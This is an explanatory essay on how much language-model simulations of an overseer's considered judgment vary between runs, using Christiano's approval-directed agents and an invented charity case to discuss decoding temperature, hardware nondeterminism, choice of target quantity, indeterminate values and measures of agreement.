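# Sampling variance when language models simulate an overseer's reflection

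## What is being simulated, and where the randomness enters

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that chooses actions by estimating how highly one particular person, its overseer, would rate each one after careful thought. The overseer rarely does that thinking, but a language model can simulate it. The model receives a description of the overseer and the action, and tries to work out what the overseer would conclude after thinking at length. This process is called simulated reflection, and a run is one complete execution of it, from the inputs to a final answer. Runs with identical inputs sometimes give different answers, so anyone who wants the system to act on the result has to know how much the answers vary and why.

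### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed the training of AI from human feedback, described the idea in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay about a man called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Writing $R(a)$ for the overseer's considered rating of action $a$, the agent's choice is

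$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[R(a)].$$

Arthur uses Hugh's expected rating because it usually cannot tell exactly what Hugh would say. Christiano expects such an agent to fail more gently than a goal-directed one, which picks whatever action best brings about some outcome. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur becomes a half-hearted assistant, but it does not pursue a mistaken goal with all its ability. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits Arthur's performance.

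Much of the appeal depends on the rating being hypothetical. Hugh can oversee many agents at once, including agents that make billions of small decisions a second, because he never has to rate anything himself. The imagined Hugh can also think for longer than any real decision would justify, with assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. The real Hugh could only give the answer he can reach in a few minutes, so something has to predict the longer answer from what he has said and done. Christiano left open what would make that prediction and supposed, as the easy case, a black box that can handle questions in ordinary language. He would ask it roughly this: if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to rate this action from 0 to 1, what would he answer? A present-day language model can be given that question almost word for word.

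Christiano limited the reflection to a "few hours" because he worried that a very long process might change the person doing it, who could come to care less about the real world or decide that it is a simulation. A few hours at a desk under normal conditions seemed to him close enough to ordinary life to be safe. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written extensively about these proposals, objected that the phrase "considered it at length" does not define reflection, so the designer has to specify what counts as reflection or the system has to learn it. Either way, the process has to start from an accurate picture of the present person.

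Dai's objection also matters for measurement. If one prompt gives the overseer three hours alone and another gives her three hours with her treasurer, the simulations are answering different questions, and a difference between their answers is not noise. Whoever builds the simulation has to write down the conditions before counting any answers.

### A charity director and twenty runs

In an invented case, the director of a charity oversees an AI assistant that keeps the books. The assistant finds that, because of an accounting error, last year's report to a donor overstated how much of the donor's grant had reached the programme it was for. Nobody has asked about the error. Would the director, on reflection, approve of the assistant telling the donor anyway?

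The prompt sets out the facts, a selection of the director's past decisions and emails, and the conditions of the reflection (three hours at her desk with the accounts and the grant agreement). Each run has to end in a verdict of approve or reject, although the prompt could instead ask for a score, such as approval from 0 to 100. Twenty runs give 12 approvals and 8 rejections.

The director was the same in all twenty runs. The 12–8 split is weak evidence of a lean toward either answer, since a fair coin tossed twenty times splits at least that unevenly about half the time. The disagreement might come entirely from the way the model generates text. It might also reflect indeterminacy, meaning that the director's values do not fix one answer and sound reflection could end in either.

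The simulation can take several forms. In a single judgment, the model answers the prompt immediately with a word or a number. In a chain of thought, it writes out its reasoning, for instance about what the charity owes the donor and how the board would react, before giving a verdict. In a debate, two instances of the model argue opposite sides for several turns, and a judge, another call to a language model, reads the transcript and decides.

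It is harder than it used to be to get a single judgment with no reasoning before it, because many current models reason before they answer whether or not the user wants them to. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent repeated identical requests to fourteen commercial deployments, each a model reached through a particular provider. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did not accept the settings that switch reasoning off. Even a one-word verdict from such a model usually follows a chain of thought.

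### How a model samples its words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces them one at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out the loop:

1. The model processes all the text so far and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands.
2. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.
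3. The decoder, the part of the software that selects tokens, draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. Each token owns a stretch of that interval as long as its probability, and the number picks the token whose stretch it lands in.
4. The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the loop starts again.

Temperature, written $T$, enters at the second step. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

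$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal work through a customer-service agent with four candidate next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Candidate token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
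| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

The scores are the same in every column.

In the charity example, suppose the simulation is a single judgment and, at temperature 1, the verdict token has probability 0.60 of being "approve" and 0.40 of being "reject". A pseudo-random number below 0.60 produces an approval, so twenty runs produce twelve approvals on average. By the formula, the probability of approval falls to 0.55 at temperature 2 and rises to 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.98 at 0.1. Whoever controls the temperature can move the expected count from eleven approvals to nearly twenty without learning anything about the director. Fixing the seed, the starting point of the pseudo-random numbers, does not help either. It makes a run repeatable under controlled conditions, but the repeated run is still one draw from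 the same distribution.

With a chain of thought there are hundreds or thousands of draws before the verdict, and each one becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. An early difference can therefore steer everything after it. Suppose 51% of runs open with the question of who may speak for the charity, and 49% open with what the donor is owed. Of the runs that open with authority, 30% end in approval. Of those that open with the donor, 90% do. The overall approval rate is

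$$0.51 \times 0.30 + 0.49 \times 0.90 = 0.594,$$

which again comes to about 12 in 20. But over a third of the disagreement now goes back to a near coin-flip in the first sentence: two runs picked at random reach different verdicts about 48% of the time, and that would fall to about 30% if both runs in every pair shared an opening. Reading any one chain would not reveal this, because each would look like a reasonable argument for its own conclusion. Hydari and Iqbal add that such variation does not imply a hidden random search among lines of reasoning inside the network. A reasoning trace is just a longer series of sampled tokens.

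A debate adds more places where randomness can enter. The first speaker's argument shapes the reply, the reply shapes the rebuttal, and the judge's output is also sampled. More sampling doesn't necessarily make the final conclusions vary more, since different arguments can lead to the same conclusion. Whether they do has to be measured for each form of simulation.

### What temperature zero does

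Setting the temperature to zero hides the model's uncertainty without removing it, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The formula would divide by zero at that setting, so software typically switches to greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. On the single judgment, greedy decoding turns a 60–40 distribution into twenty approvals out of twenty. It would do the same to a 99–1 distribution, so the two cases would look identical in the outputs.

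Messing also warns that in a long reasoning trace, greedy decoding can lock in early tokens that do not reflect the broader distribution of answers. This happens in the charity example. The opening about authority has 51% of the probability, so greedy decoding always picks it, and 70% of the chains that open that way end in rejection. If we simplify by treating the rest of the chain as one further choice, greedy decoding rejects in all twenty runs, although most sampled runs approve. An operator who saw only the temperature-zero result would conclude that the director was firmly against telling the donor.

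Even temperature zero does not guarantee the same output each time. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum, and graphics processors (GPUs) add in different orders depending on the hardware and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small open models with greedy decoding under twelve configurations that differed only in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, over 90% of one reasoning model's answers on a mathematics benchmark diverged between configurations, compared with 2.2% with a 32-bit format. At one point of divergence, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one output, while in the other "know" was less likely than "have" by a hundredth of a percentage point. Accuracy and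 output length also varied more for the reasoning models than for models that answer directly, which is consistent with small early differences growing along a chain of reasoning.

Under greedy decoding, shifts of that size could easily change the 51–49 opening, but probably not the charity's 60–40 verdict token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) tracked token probabilities across several GPUs and batch sizes. It found significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible effect near 0 or 1, so numerical noise has the most effect when the model doesn't strongly favor one token.

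Even identical requests to the same service can get different answers. Horace He, writing in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this primarily to changes in server load, which change the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). Rounding makes the result sensitive to batch size, so the verdict on the charity's donor can depend on how many other people are using the service. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that answers can diverge even when requests are sent strictly one at a time, depending on whether the server reuses stored computation for part of the prompt.

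Suzuki tested the batching explanation on a self-hosted copy of the open model Gemma 4 31B, with eight senders making requests at once. In a mode that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 350 outputs matched byte for byte. With that mode off and everything else the same, the output varied on 58 of 70 prompts, though the label, the equivalent of a verdict here, changed on only 5. So the noise can be removed, though doing so increased running time by 18% in that test. The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% fall in throughput when one request out of eleven required identical outputs, while *CoRun* (2026) describes a faster method, with throughput 15% to 324% higher than the batch-independent approach.

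Most users of commercial models can't control any of this, and often they can't control temperature either. Eight of Suzuki's fourteen deployments rejected a temperature of zero, and four more accepted the setting but, according to the provider's documentation, ignore it. The remaining two served the same older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at temperature zero and without reasoning. Its label changed within a day on 4 of 70 prompts through one provider and on none through the other. It makes more sense for the charity to sample many runs and count the verdicts than to look for a setting that makes them agree. Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmarks use several sampled runs and report error bars where the computing budget allows.

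### Sampling variance and systematic error

Sampling variance is the variation between runs that share the same model, prompt and settings. It includes both the deliberate random draws and the numerical noise from the server, which an outside user generally cannot separate. Systematic error is error that the runs share. If the prompt omits that the director promised the board she would clear all donor correspondence with it first, every run lacks that fact. If training has inclined the model towards disclosure, that bias affects every run.

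Scores make the difference easy to compute. Suppose the director, given her three hours, would rate the disclosure at 45 out of 100. The simulated scores centre on 60, with a standard deviation of 15 between runs. The systematic error $b$ is then 15 points, and so is the spread $\sigma$. For the average of $n$ independent runs, the expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = 225 + \frac{225}{n}.$$

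Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 21 points for a single run and about 15.4 for an average of twenty. Averaging two thousand runs reduces the error to 15.0, and no number of runs reduces it below that. The average would settle very precisely on 60, which is on the wrong side of the midpoint.

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) provides evidence that stable answers can be wrong in this way. Akimitsu gave 38 models sixty graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, and asked each version five times with a requested temperature of zero. The passage cut the rate of correct answers by about 12 percentage points but barely changed how consistent the answers were across the five repetitions. When the models were not asked to explain themselves, consistency averaged 0.860 without the passage and 0.867 with it, on a scale where 1 means the answer never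 changed. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models varied their answers.

Akimitsu could see the errors because each problem had a verified solution. The charity has no verified answers to check against, so the same omission from the prompt could produce a 12–8 or 20–0 split with no sign in the runs that something was missing.

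## Choosing what the simulation should estimate

The charity cannot check its twenty runs against a verified answer, but it can decide what would count as a correct one. The target quantity is the feature of the overseer's reflection that the simulation has to estimate. It might be a number, such as the director's average approval, or a single word, approve or reject. The charity has to choose the target before measuring variance, because the eight rejections are noise under some targets and part of the right answer under others.

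### Four target quantities

Suppose the director could reflect on the disclosure many times, each time starting fresh from the same morning with the same accounts and the same three hours. The reflections might not all end alike. On one occasion she reads the grant agreement first, and on another she starts with the minutes of the last board meeting. Let $S$ be the score and $V$ the verdict at the end of one such reflection, picked at random. There are at least four things a simulation could try to estimate:

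- The mean score, $\mathbb{E}[S]$, which averages over all the reflections she might have. This is the quantity that Arthur maximizes.
- The most likely verdict, $\arg\max_v P(V=v)$, which is the one that more of her reflections would reach than any other.
- The whole distribution, meaning how often reflection would end in each verdict or at each score.
- Only what all the reflections agree on. In this sense she approves only if every reflection ends in approval, and she prefers one action to another only if every reflection scores it higher.

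If the target is the mean, averaging reduces the effect of spread between runs, as long as the errors fall evenly on both sides. If the target is the whole distribution, the spread is part of what the charity wants to know. A simulator that answered 60 every time would have no variance and might have the right mean, but it would misrepresent a director whose reflections range from 40 to 80. If the target is the most likely verdict, spread matters only when it makes that verdict hard to identify.

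The agreement target is much more sensitive to faulty runs than the others are. Suppose every sound reflection would end in approval, but each run has a 5% chance of going wrong and ending in rejection. With twenty runs, the chance of at least one rejection is $1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$, so the charity would wrongly conclude nearly two times in three that the director's reflections disagree. With a hundred runs, the chance is over 99%. More runs help with the other three targets, but they make this mistake more likely unless the charity tolerates a few rejections.

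A well-known precedent for caring about agreement comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, who proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. crazy88, the pseudonymous co-author of an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes his condition that the AI should act "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". Under such a condition, if some reflections score telling the donor above waiting and others score it below, neither action ranks above the other, and an agent that must choose between them needs a further rule.

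The whole distribution determines the other three quantities, so it makes sense to record the score and verdict of every run whichever target the charity picks. The distribution is also the hardest of the four to estimate well, because an outcome that occurs in one reflection out of a hundred will usually be missing from twenty runs.

### The bridge

Rare outcomes cause trouble for the mean as well. In his essay on Arbital, Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge that may collapse. Arthur puts the chance of collapse at 1%, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will happen. Suppose Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. If the bridge is sound, crossing gets the 1, and if it is not, staying off does. The expected ratings are

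$$\mathbb{E}[R(\text{cross})] = 0.99, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R(\text{stay off})] = 0.01,$$

so Arthur drives across, even if all it stands to gain is a few minutes.

Arthur has calculated the mean correctly, but the ratings are the problem. When they can only be 1 or 0, an action's expected rating is just the probability that it is the best one, which doesn't depend on how bad the other outcome would be. The most likely verdict doesn't depend on that either, and changing the rating scale can't fix it, because a Hugh who knows the facts would say "cross" 99 times out of 100 however bad the outcome was in the remaining case.

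Christiano offers two remedies and thinks Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can make his ratings reflect the stakes, with a terrible rating for wrongly driving onto the bridge and a small penalty for too much caution. He can also rate actions *ex ante*, based on what Arthur could know at the time, so crossing earns a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe.

These remedies work out differently in a simulation. Say that Hugh rates a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0 and staying off 0.995. Staying off now has the higher expected rating, 0.995 against 0.99 for crossing. But if each run simulates a Hugh who already knows the state of the bridge, only one run in a hundred contains a collapse, and 82% of batches of twenty runs contain none. In those batches, crossing averages exactly 1 with no spread. The gap of 0.005 would reach two standard errors only after about 1,600 runs. Rating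 *ex ante* avoids this because each run simulates a Hugh who knows only that the chance of collapse is 1%, so he can take that risk into account in every run.

The charity could easily make the same mistake. Suppose there is a small chance that the donor reacts to the disclosure by withdrawing the grant, which would close the programme. If the prompt doesn't mention this, the model may invent a reaction in each run, and in most runs it will probably invent a grateful donor. The charity would do better to state the chance of withdrawal in the prompt and ask for a score that reflects how much harm withdrawal would do.

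### When most runs approve and the mean does not

Scores that reflect the stakes can still leave the mean and the most likely verdict in conflict. Suppose that 60% of runs score telling the donor at 60 out of 100, and the other 40% score it at 0. Most runs are above the midpoint, so the most likely verdict is approve. The mean is

$$0.6 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 0 = 36.$$

Now suppose the alternative is to wait until the director can deal with it herself, and that waiting scores 45 in every run. Telling the donor scores higher than waiting in 60% of runs, but waiting has the higher mean score. More runs won't resolve this conflict, because both results correctly describe the same distribution.

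Whether to follow the mean or the most likely verdict depends largely on what the zeros represent. They might stand for real damage, such as breaking a promise to the board, on a scale where equal differences in score represent equal differences in how good the result would be. In that case the low mean is correct, and this is the bridge case again with much worse odds. But the model might also be using 0 loosely to mean "reject". If those zeros had been 30s, the mean would have been 48, which would have favored telling the donor. The most likely verdict would not have changed. This stability is its main advantage, although it comes from ignoring how strongly each reflection approves or disapproves.

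The mean is also misleading about the director. Someone who saw only the 36 would imagine a person with mild doubts, but no run ended near 36. If a person is going to read the result, the two clusters are more informative than their average.

The charity should choose the target before counting the runs, because the choice can reverse the answer. An operator who chose afterwards could pick whichever target supported the action they already preferred.

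### Whether reflection has a single outcome

Arthur's rule makes the most obvious sense when Hugh would give one particular answer and Arthur doesn't know it. Christiano notes in a later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, that a formal version of the rule would have to define "upon reflection". Whatever the definition, the agent needs one value for each action. Philosophers have long argued about whether idealizing a person's judgment yields a single value.

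What Rosati (1995) calls Ideal Advisor theories hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. Rosati associates these theories with Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. On such views, the informed self would settle on one life as the best, or on several that tie. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. One of his objections, known as "too many voices", is that a person's outlook changes over time, and so would the outlook of her fully informed counterpart. She therefore has a series of ideal advisors, one for each moment, and their advice may conflict.

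As crazy88 explains, each of the obvious answers has a problem. Picking the advisor from one particular moment looks arbitrary. The assumption that the advisors would agree is substantial and needs its own defense. Combining their advice requires some way to trade one advisor's preferences off against another's, and so does taking the mean score. To average a 60 from one reflection with a 0 from another, the charity has to assume that both versions of the director use the scale in the same way.

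Sobel also objects that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one may leave her unable to experience another without bias. Her judgment would then depend on the order of her experiences. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further point that the limitations these theories idealize away help to shape how people value things. Three hours at a desk removes few of the director's limitations, so the charity faces only a mild form of this problem. Still, if she reads letters from families in the programme first, she may read the grant agreement differently.

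A more general difficulty is that somebody has to choose the procedure for idealizing the director. If her values were consistent, better information would only correct her mistakes about how to pursue them. But her values may conflict. Even if she knew everything about the accounts, the donor and the board, those facts wouldn't determine how she should choose between candor and loyalty to her colleagues.

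The director's present attitudes might determine how she should reflect, but she may be as torn about that as she is about what to do. Appealing to her idealized attitudes is circular, and far too many procedures would pass the test of being endorsed by the person who comes out of them. For example, a process that turned her into a zealot for disclosure would also leave her grateful for having gone through it. She could add another round of reflection to check the last one, but she would need a reason to trust that round too. If this argument is right, she has to decide to some extent which reflections count, and her idealized values are not a fixed standard that each run measures with some error.

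More information may not narrow the possibilities much either. It rules out plans that rest on mistakes, but it also reveals options that the director had never considered and would like. The same starting values could therefore lead to several idealized directors who are all coherent and well informed but disagree with one another. Choosing the one closest to the present director would require a measure of closeness, and that choice would favor her current views even though the reason for idealizing was that they might be mistaken. The idealized directors could vote, but different voting rules can produce different winners, and the real director might see little reason to follow the result of a procedure she can't understand.

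crazy88 replies that such objections do more damage to a definition of value than to a method of estimating it. A definition has to give an unambiguous answer in every case, whereas a method can be useful if it is reasonably accurate. The essay suggests a parliament, an idea it takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One would simulate versions of a person from various starting times and along various paths, and let some of them vote and trade with one another. Yudkowsky took a similar line in a comment on crazy88's essay. There are never too many voices, he wrote, only as many as the available hardware can model, and his original proposal had already called for evaluating a spread of possibilities.

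That reply makes the distribution a defensible target, but someone still has to decide which reflections belong in it. The essay acknowledges that if most possible paths drive the person mad, mad members would decide the vote in a parliament chosen at random. The charity has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its count of twenty runs represents the director's possible reflections only if the model samples them in roughly the right proportions.

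Another possible reply is to let the actual person choose. If several idealized directors are equally coherent and equally well informed, the real director may decide which of them to follow. Although she is the least informed party, she wouldn't be overruling better judgment, because she would be choosing only among candidates that have all passed the same test. In practice, the charity could show her the best argument from an approving run and the best from a rejecting run, and ask which she would rather be guided by. This works only if both runs are sound. If the rejecting run relied on a misreading of the grant agreement, one of her two options would be a mistake.

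Reflection could also proceed in small steps, with the director at each step endorsing the next. The first step might remove tiredness and time pressure, which hardly anyone would object to. The rested director then decides what to read, the better-read director decides whom to consult, and so on, so nobody has to specify the final ideal in advance. Christiano's essay on Arbital relies on something similar for building stronger overseers. He expects a series of gradually improving overseers to converge on the desired result if the simple ones can recognize the improvements and approve of them.

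This seems a good way to avoid a disastrous endpoint, but it doesn't guarantee a unique one. The rested director might be equally happy to talk to her treasurer or to the donor's grants officer, and the two conversations could lead her to different verdicts. The method probably helps most at the start, when the obstacles are obvious.

The philosophical arguments are mostly about whole lives and entire systems of value, so the director may well reach the same answer about the donor, a question of bookkeeping, in every reasonable reflection. Even if her answers about the donor differed, she would presumably always reject falsifying the accounts to hide the error. But the arguments make indeterminacy a serious possibility, so the charity can't assume that the eight rejections are mistakes.

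### Forcing one answer when several are acceptable

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the format of a question can hide indeterminacy when language models are used as judges. Developers usually validate a judge by collecting several human ratings of each item, merging them into one label that they treat as correct, and counting how often the judge agrees with it. But an item may have more than one reasonable rating. Whether a remark is toxic, for example, can depend on its cultural context. A forced-choice question still makes the rater pick one answer. Raters can instead mark every answer they find acceptable, giving what the paper calls a response set.

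An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), traces forced-choice ratings back to the answers that raters would consistently accept when careful, their lapses of attention, and the way they pick when they accept more than one answer. The charity can apply this framework to its runs. Leave out the lapses, and let $a$ be the share of runs in which only approval is acceptable and $b$ the share in which both verdicts are. If a run of the latter kind picks approval with probability $f$, then

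$$P(\text{approve}) = a + f\,b.$$

Very different sets of runs produce the same 60% under this formula:

| Only approval acceptable | Only rejection acceptable | Both acceptable | Chance of picking approval when both are | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | does not arise | 60% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% |

The earlier version proves in general that infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced-choice split. In the charity example, the top row describes a real conflict, because four in ten reflections rule out telling the donor. In the bottom row, the director would accept either course, so the 12–8 split shows only how the model picks when it has no reason to prefer one. In the bottom two rows, every reflection accepts approval, so approval would satisfy even a target that requires complete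 agreement, although 40% of the forced verdicts are rejections.

The researchers tested what happens when developers ignore this, using 11 rating tasks and, in the final paper, nine commercial models. In the earlier version, they asked each model both kinds of question, with ten samples per item, and found that models differed widely in how they chose between acceptable answers. On a summary-fluency task, they estimated how often a model that chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. The estimates ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

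They then chose judges by various measures of agreement and tested how well those judges filtered content and estimated how common a property was. According to the final paper, judges selected by the usual forced-choice validation performed as much as 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. In one example from the earlier version, the choice of judge added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

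The human data in these comparisons are partly hypothetical because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer, and varied that assumption across the range they had seen in the models. When they assumed it happened rarely, a forced-choice measure that compared whole distributions of ratings did nearly as well as response sets. The gap widened once the chance of accepting the other answer reached about 0.2 to 0.3. So the 31% is the largest loss they found, and the loss in each application depends on how much indeterminacy there is.

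Their first recommendation is to state in the question what a rater should do when several answers are acceptable. For the charity, that means adding a third verdict, "she would accept either". The prompt should reserve this verdict for cases where the director would be content with either course, and offer a separate answer for cases where the model can't tell what she would think. Otherwise one count would mix the director's indifference with the model's ignorance. If the ratings already exist, the researchers found that collecting both kinds of answer for only 100 items recovered most of the benefit. The method covers only questions with a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't carry over directly to scores from 0 to 100.

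### Three explanations for a 12–8 split

Even with a better-designed question, the variation could come from the director or from the model. Suppose for simplicity that each of her reflections would end firmly in one verdict. The charity's split could then mean that her values are settled but a noisy simulator often gets them wrong. It could also mean that her values are unsettled and the simulator accurately reproduces the different verdicts she could reach. Or her values may be somewhat unsettled and the simulator somewhat noisy.

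A small model shows how little the count by itself can distinguish these. Let $p$ be the share of her sound reflections that end in approval. Let $q$ be the probability that a run correctly reports the outcome of the reflection it is simulating, and assume that errors are equally likely in either direction. A run ends in approval with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Setting that to 0.6 and rearranging gives

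$$(2p-1)(2q-1) = 0.2.$$

There are many solutions, including these:

| Explanation | Reflections that end in approval ($p$) | Runs that are correct ($q$) | Most likely verdict | What all reflections agree on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled on approval, noisy simulator | 100% | 60% | approve | approve |
| Unsettled, faithful simulator | 60% | 100% | approve | nothing |
| Mixture | 70% | 75% | approve | nothing |
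| Settled on rejection, simulator usually wrong | 0% | 40% | reject | reject |

The most likely verdict is the most reliable target. It is "approve" in every row except the last, where the simulator is wrong more often than right. The share of approvals is much less reliable. In the top row it should be 100%, but it is 60% across the runs. Averaging can't correct this, because when every sound reflection ends in approval, each mistaken run lowers the share, so random flips in individual runs become a systematic error in the average. The same flips make a settled director look divided, which distorts the estimates of both the distribution and agreement.

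Twenty runs would give a standard error of 11 points. If the charity reported 60% approval with only that error, it would in effect assume that $q$ is 1. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2026) criticizes the same habit in model evaluation. When developers use language models as judges without reference scores, they implicitly account for sampling variability but ignore their uncertainty about how good the judge is, which would be justified if the judge were perfectly accurate. A thousand more runs would give the charity a more precise estimate of the product in the equation, but not the values of $p$ and $q$. To estimate those separately, it needs evidence from outside the simulation, such as how the director and people like her answer similar questions.

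## Measuring how often a single judgment changes

The charity needs a good count of verdicts because any later comparison with the director's real answers will depend on it. It can't tell from the count alone whether its simulator is noisy or its director is divided. The easiest case to measure is the single judgment, where one call to the model returns one verdict.

### Repeating the call

The procedure is short:

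1. Fix everything the charity controls: the model version, the full text of the prompt, the temperature and other settings, and the order in which the prompt lists "approve" and "reject".
2. Choose the number of runs in advance, so that nobody can stop when the count happens to look right.
3. Start a new conversation for every run, so that no verdict can influence the next one.
4. Record every outcome, including refusals and answers in the wrong format, along with the time and the amount of reasoning that the provider reports.

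Keeping the model fixed is hard because its behavior can vary even under the same name and settings. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models in 1.35 million calls. Between one round of calls and another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to refuse two veterinary dilemmas. When Huang requested low reasoning effort from that model, it produced no reasoning in 96.5% of calls, so a batch with one fixed setting can still mix runs with and without reasoning.

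Leaving out refusals can make the simulation look more settled than it is. Suppose 20 runs give 12 approvals, 5 rejections and 3 refusals. Approvals make up 60% of all 20 runs, but if the charity discards the refusals, approvals make up 71% of the remaining 17.

Spreading the runs over a day or two also helps. Server load can change an answer, so twenty calls in the same minute may understate the variation in actual use.

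### Five measures of disagreement

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of runs that do not give the most common verdict. If $n_v$ of $N$ runs end in verdict $v$, then

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max_v n_v}{N}.$$

For the charity's 12 approvals and 8 rejections, that is $1 - 12/20 = 0.40$.

Pairwise disagreement is the probability that two runs picked at random give different verdicts. With two possible verdicts and a true approval rate of $p$, it equals $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.48 if the true rate is 0.6. The charity can also count pairs directly. Its twenty runs form 190 pairs, of which $12 \times 8 = 96$ disagree, or 0.505. The direct count is slightly higher because it never pairs a run with itself, and it is the better estimate when the true rate is unknown.

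Another advantage of the direct count is that a small number of runs doesn't bias it. The flip rate comes out too low with few runs, because whichever verdict happens to come up more often in a batch is counted as the most common one. A simulator that chose between two verdicts like a fair coin would have a true flip rate of 0.50, but its measured rate would average 0.41 in batches of twenty runs and 0.25 in batches of three. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore hard to compare.

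Entropy measures how unpredictable the verdict is. If $p_v$ is the share of runs that end in verdict $v$,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v,$$

in bits. It is 0 when every run agrees and 1 when two verdicts are equally common. Its main use is with three or more verdicts, where the flip rate ignores how the minority divides. With only two verdicts, all three measures rank splits in the same order, though entropy hardly separates a 12–8 split from an even one:

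| Split of 20 runs | Flip rate | Pairwise disagreement, if the split is the true rate | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 12–8 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 16–4 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 19–1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 20–0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Krippendorff's alpha applies to a whole set of questions. It compares the disagreement between runs on the same question, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the verdicts among the questions, $D_e$:

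$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Alpha is 1 when runs on the same question always agree, and 0 when they agree no more often than shuffled verdicts would. Researchers conventionally treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement. Every mismatch between verdicts counts the same, but for ratings on an ordered scale, bigger gaps can count for more, so that a 1 against a 5 lowers alpha more than a 4 against a 5.

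Suppose the charity simulates the director's verdicts on a hundred bookkeeping questions, and on each question nine in ten runs give the same verdict. Two runs on the same question then disagree 18% of the time. If half of the questions lean towards approval and half towards rejection, shuffled verdicts would disagree 50% of the time, and alpha is $1 - 0.18/0.50 = 0.64$. If all hundred questions lean towards approval, shuffled verdicts would also disagree 18% of the time, and alpha is 0. The runs agree as often as before, but the verdict no longer depends on the question. For the same reason, alpha can't describe the donor question alone. Without verdicts from other questions to shuffle in, alpha is about zero however the runs split.

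The intraclass correlation, or ICC, does a similar job for scores. It is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between questions:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_r^2},$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of the average scores across questions and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation between runs on one question. The simulated scores for the donor question had a standard deviation of 15 between runs. If that is typical, and average scores vary across questions with a standard deviation of 20, the ICC is $400/625 = 0.64$. If the questions are all much alike and their averages vary by only 5, it is $25/250 = 0.10$, though the runs are no noisier than before.

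So alpha and the ICC depend on both the simulator and the set of questions, and a low value may mean only that the questions were similar. For the decision about the donor, the flip rate and pairwise disagreement measure more directly how often the judgment changes.

### What twenty runs leave open

Any of these measures is only an estimate. A standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion is the Wilson interval. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ runs, its ends are

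$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Putting in $\hat p = 0.6$ and $n = 20$ gives an interval from 0.39 to 0.78. The flip rate could therefore be anything from 0.22 to 0.50, and the charity doesn't even know which verdict is the more common one.

The interval describes only what this model would do with this prompt, not how the director's own reflections would end.

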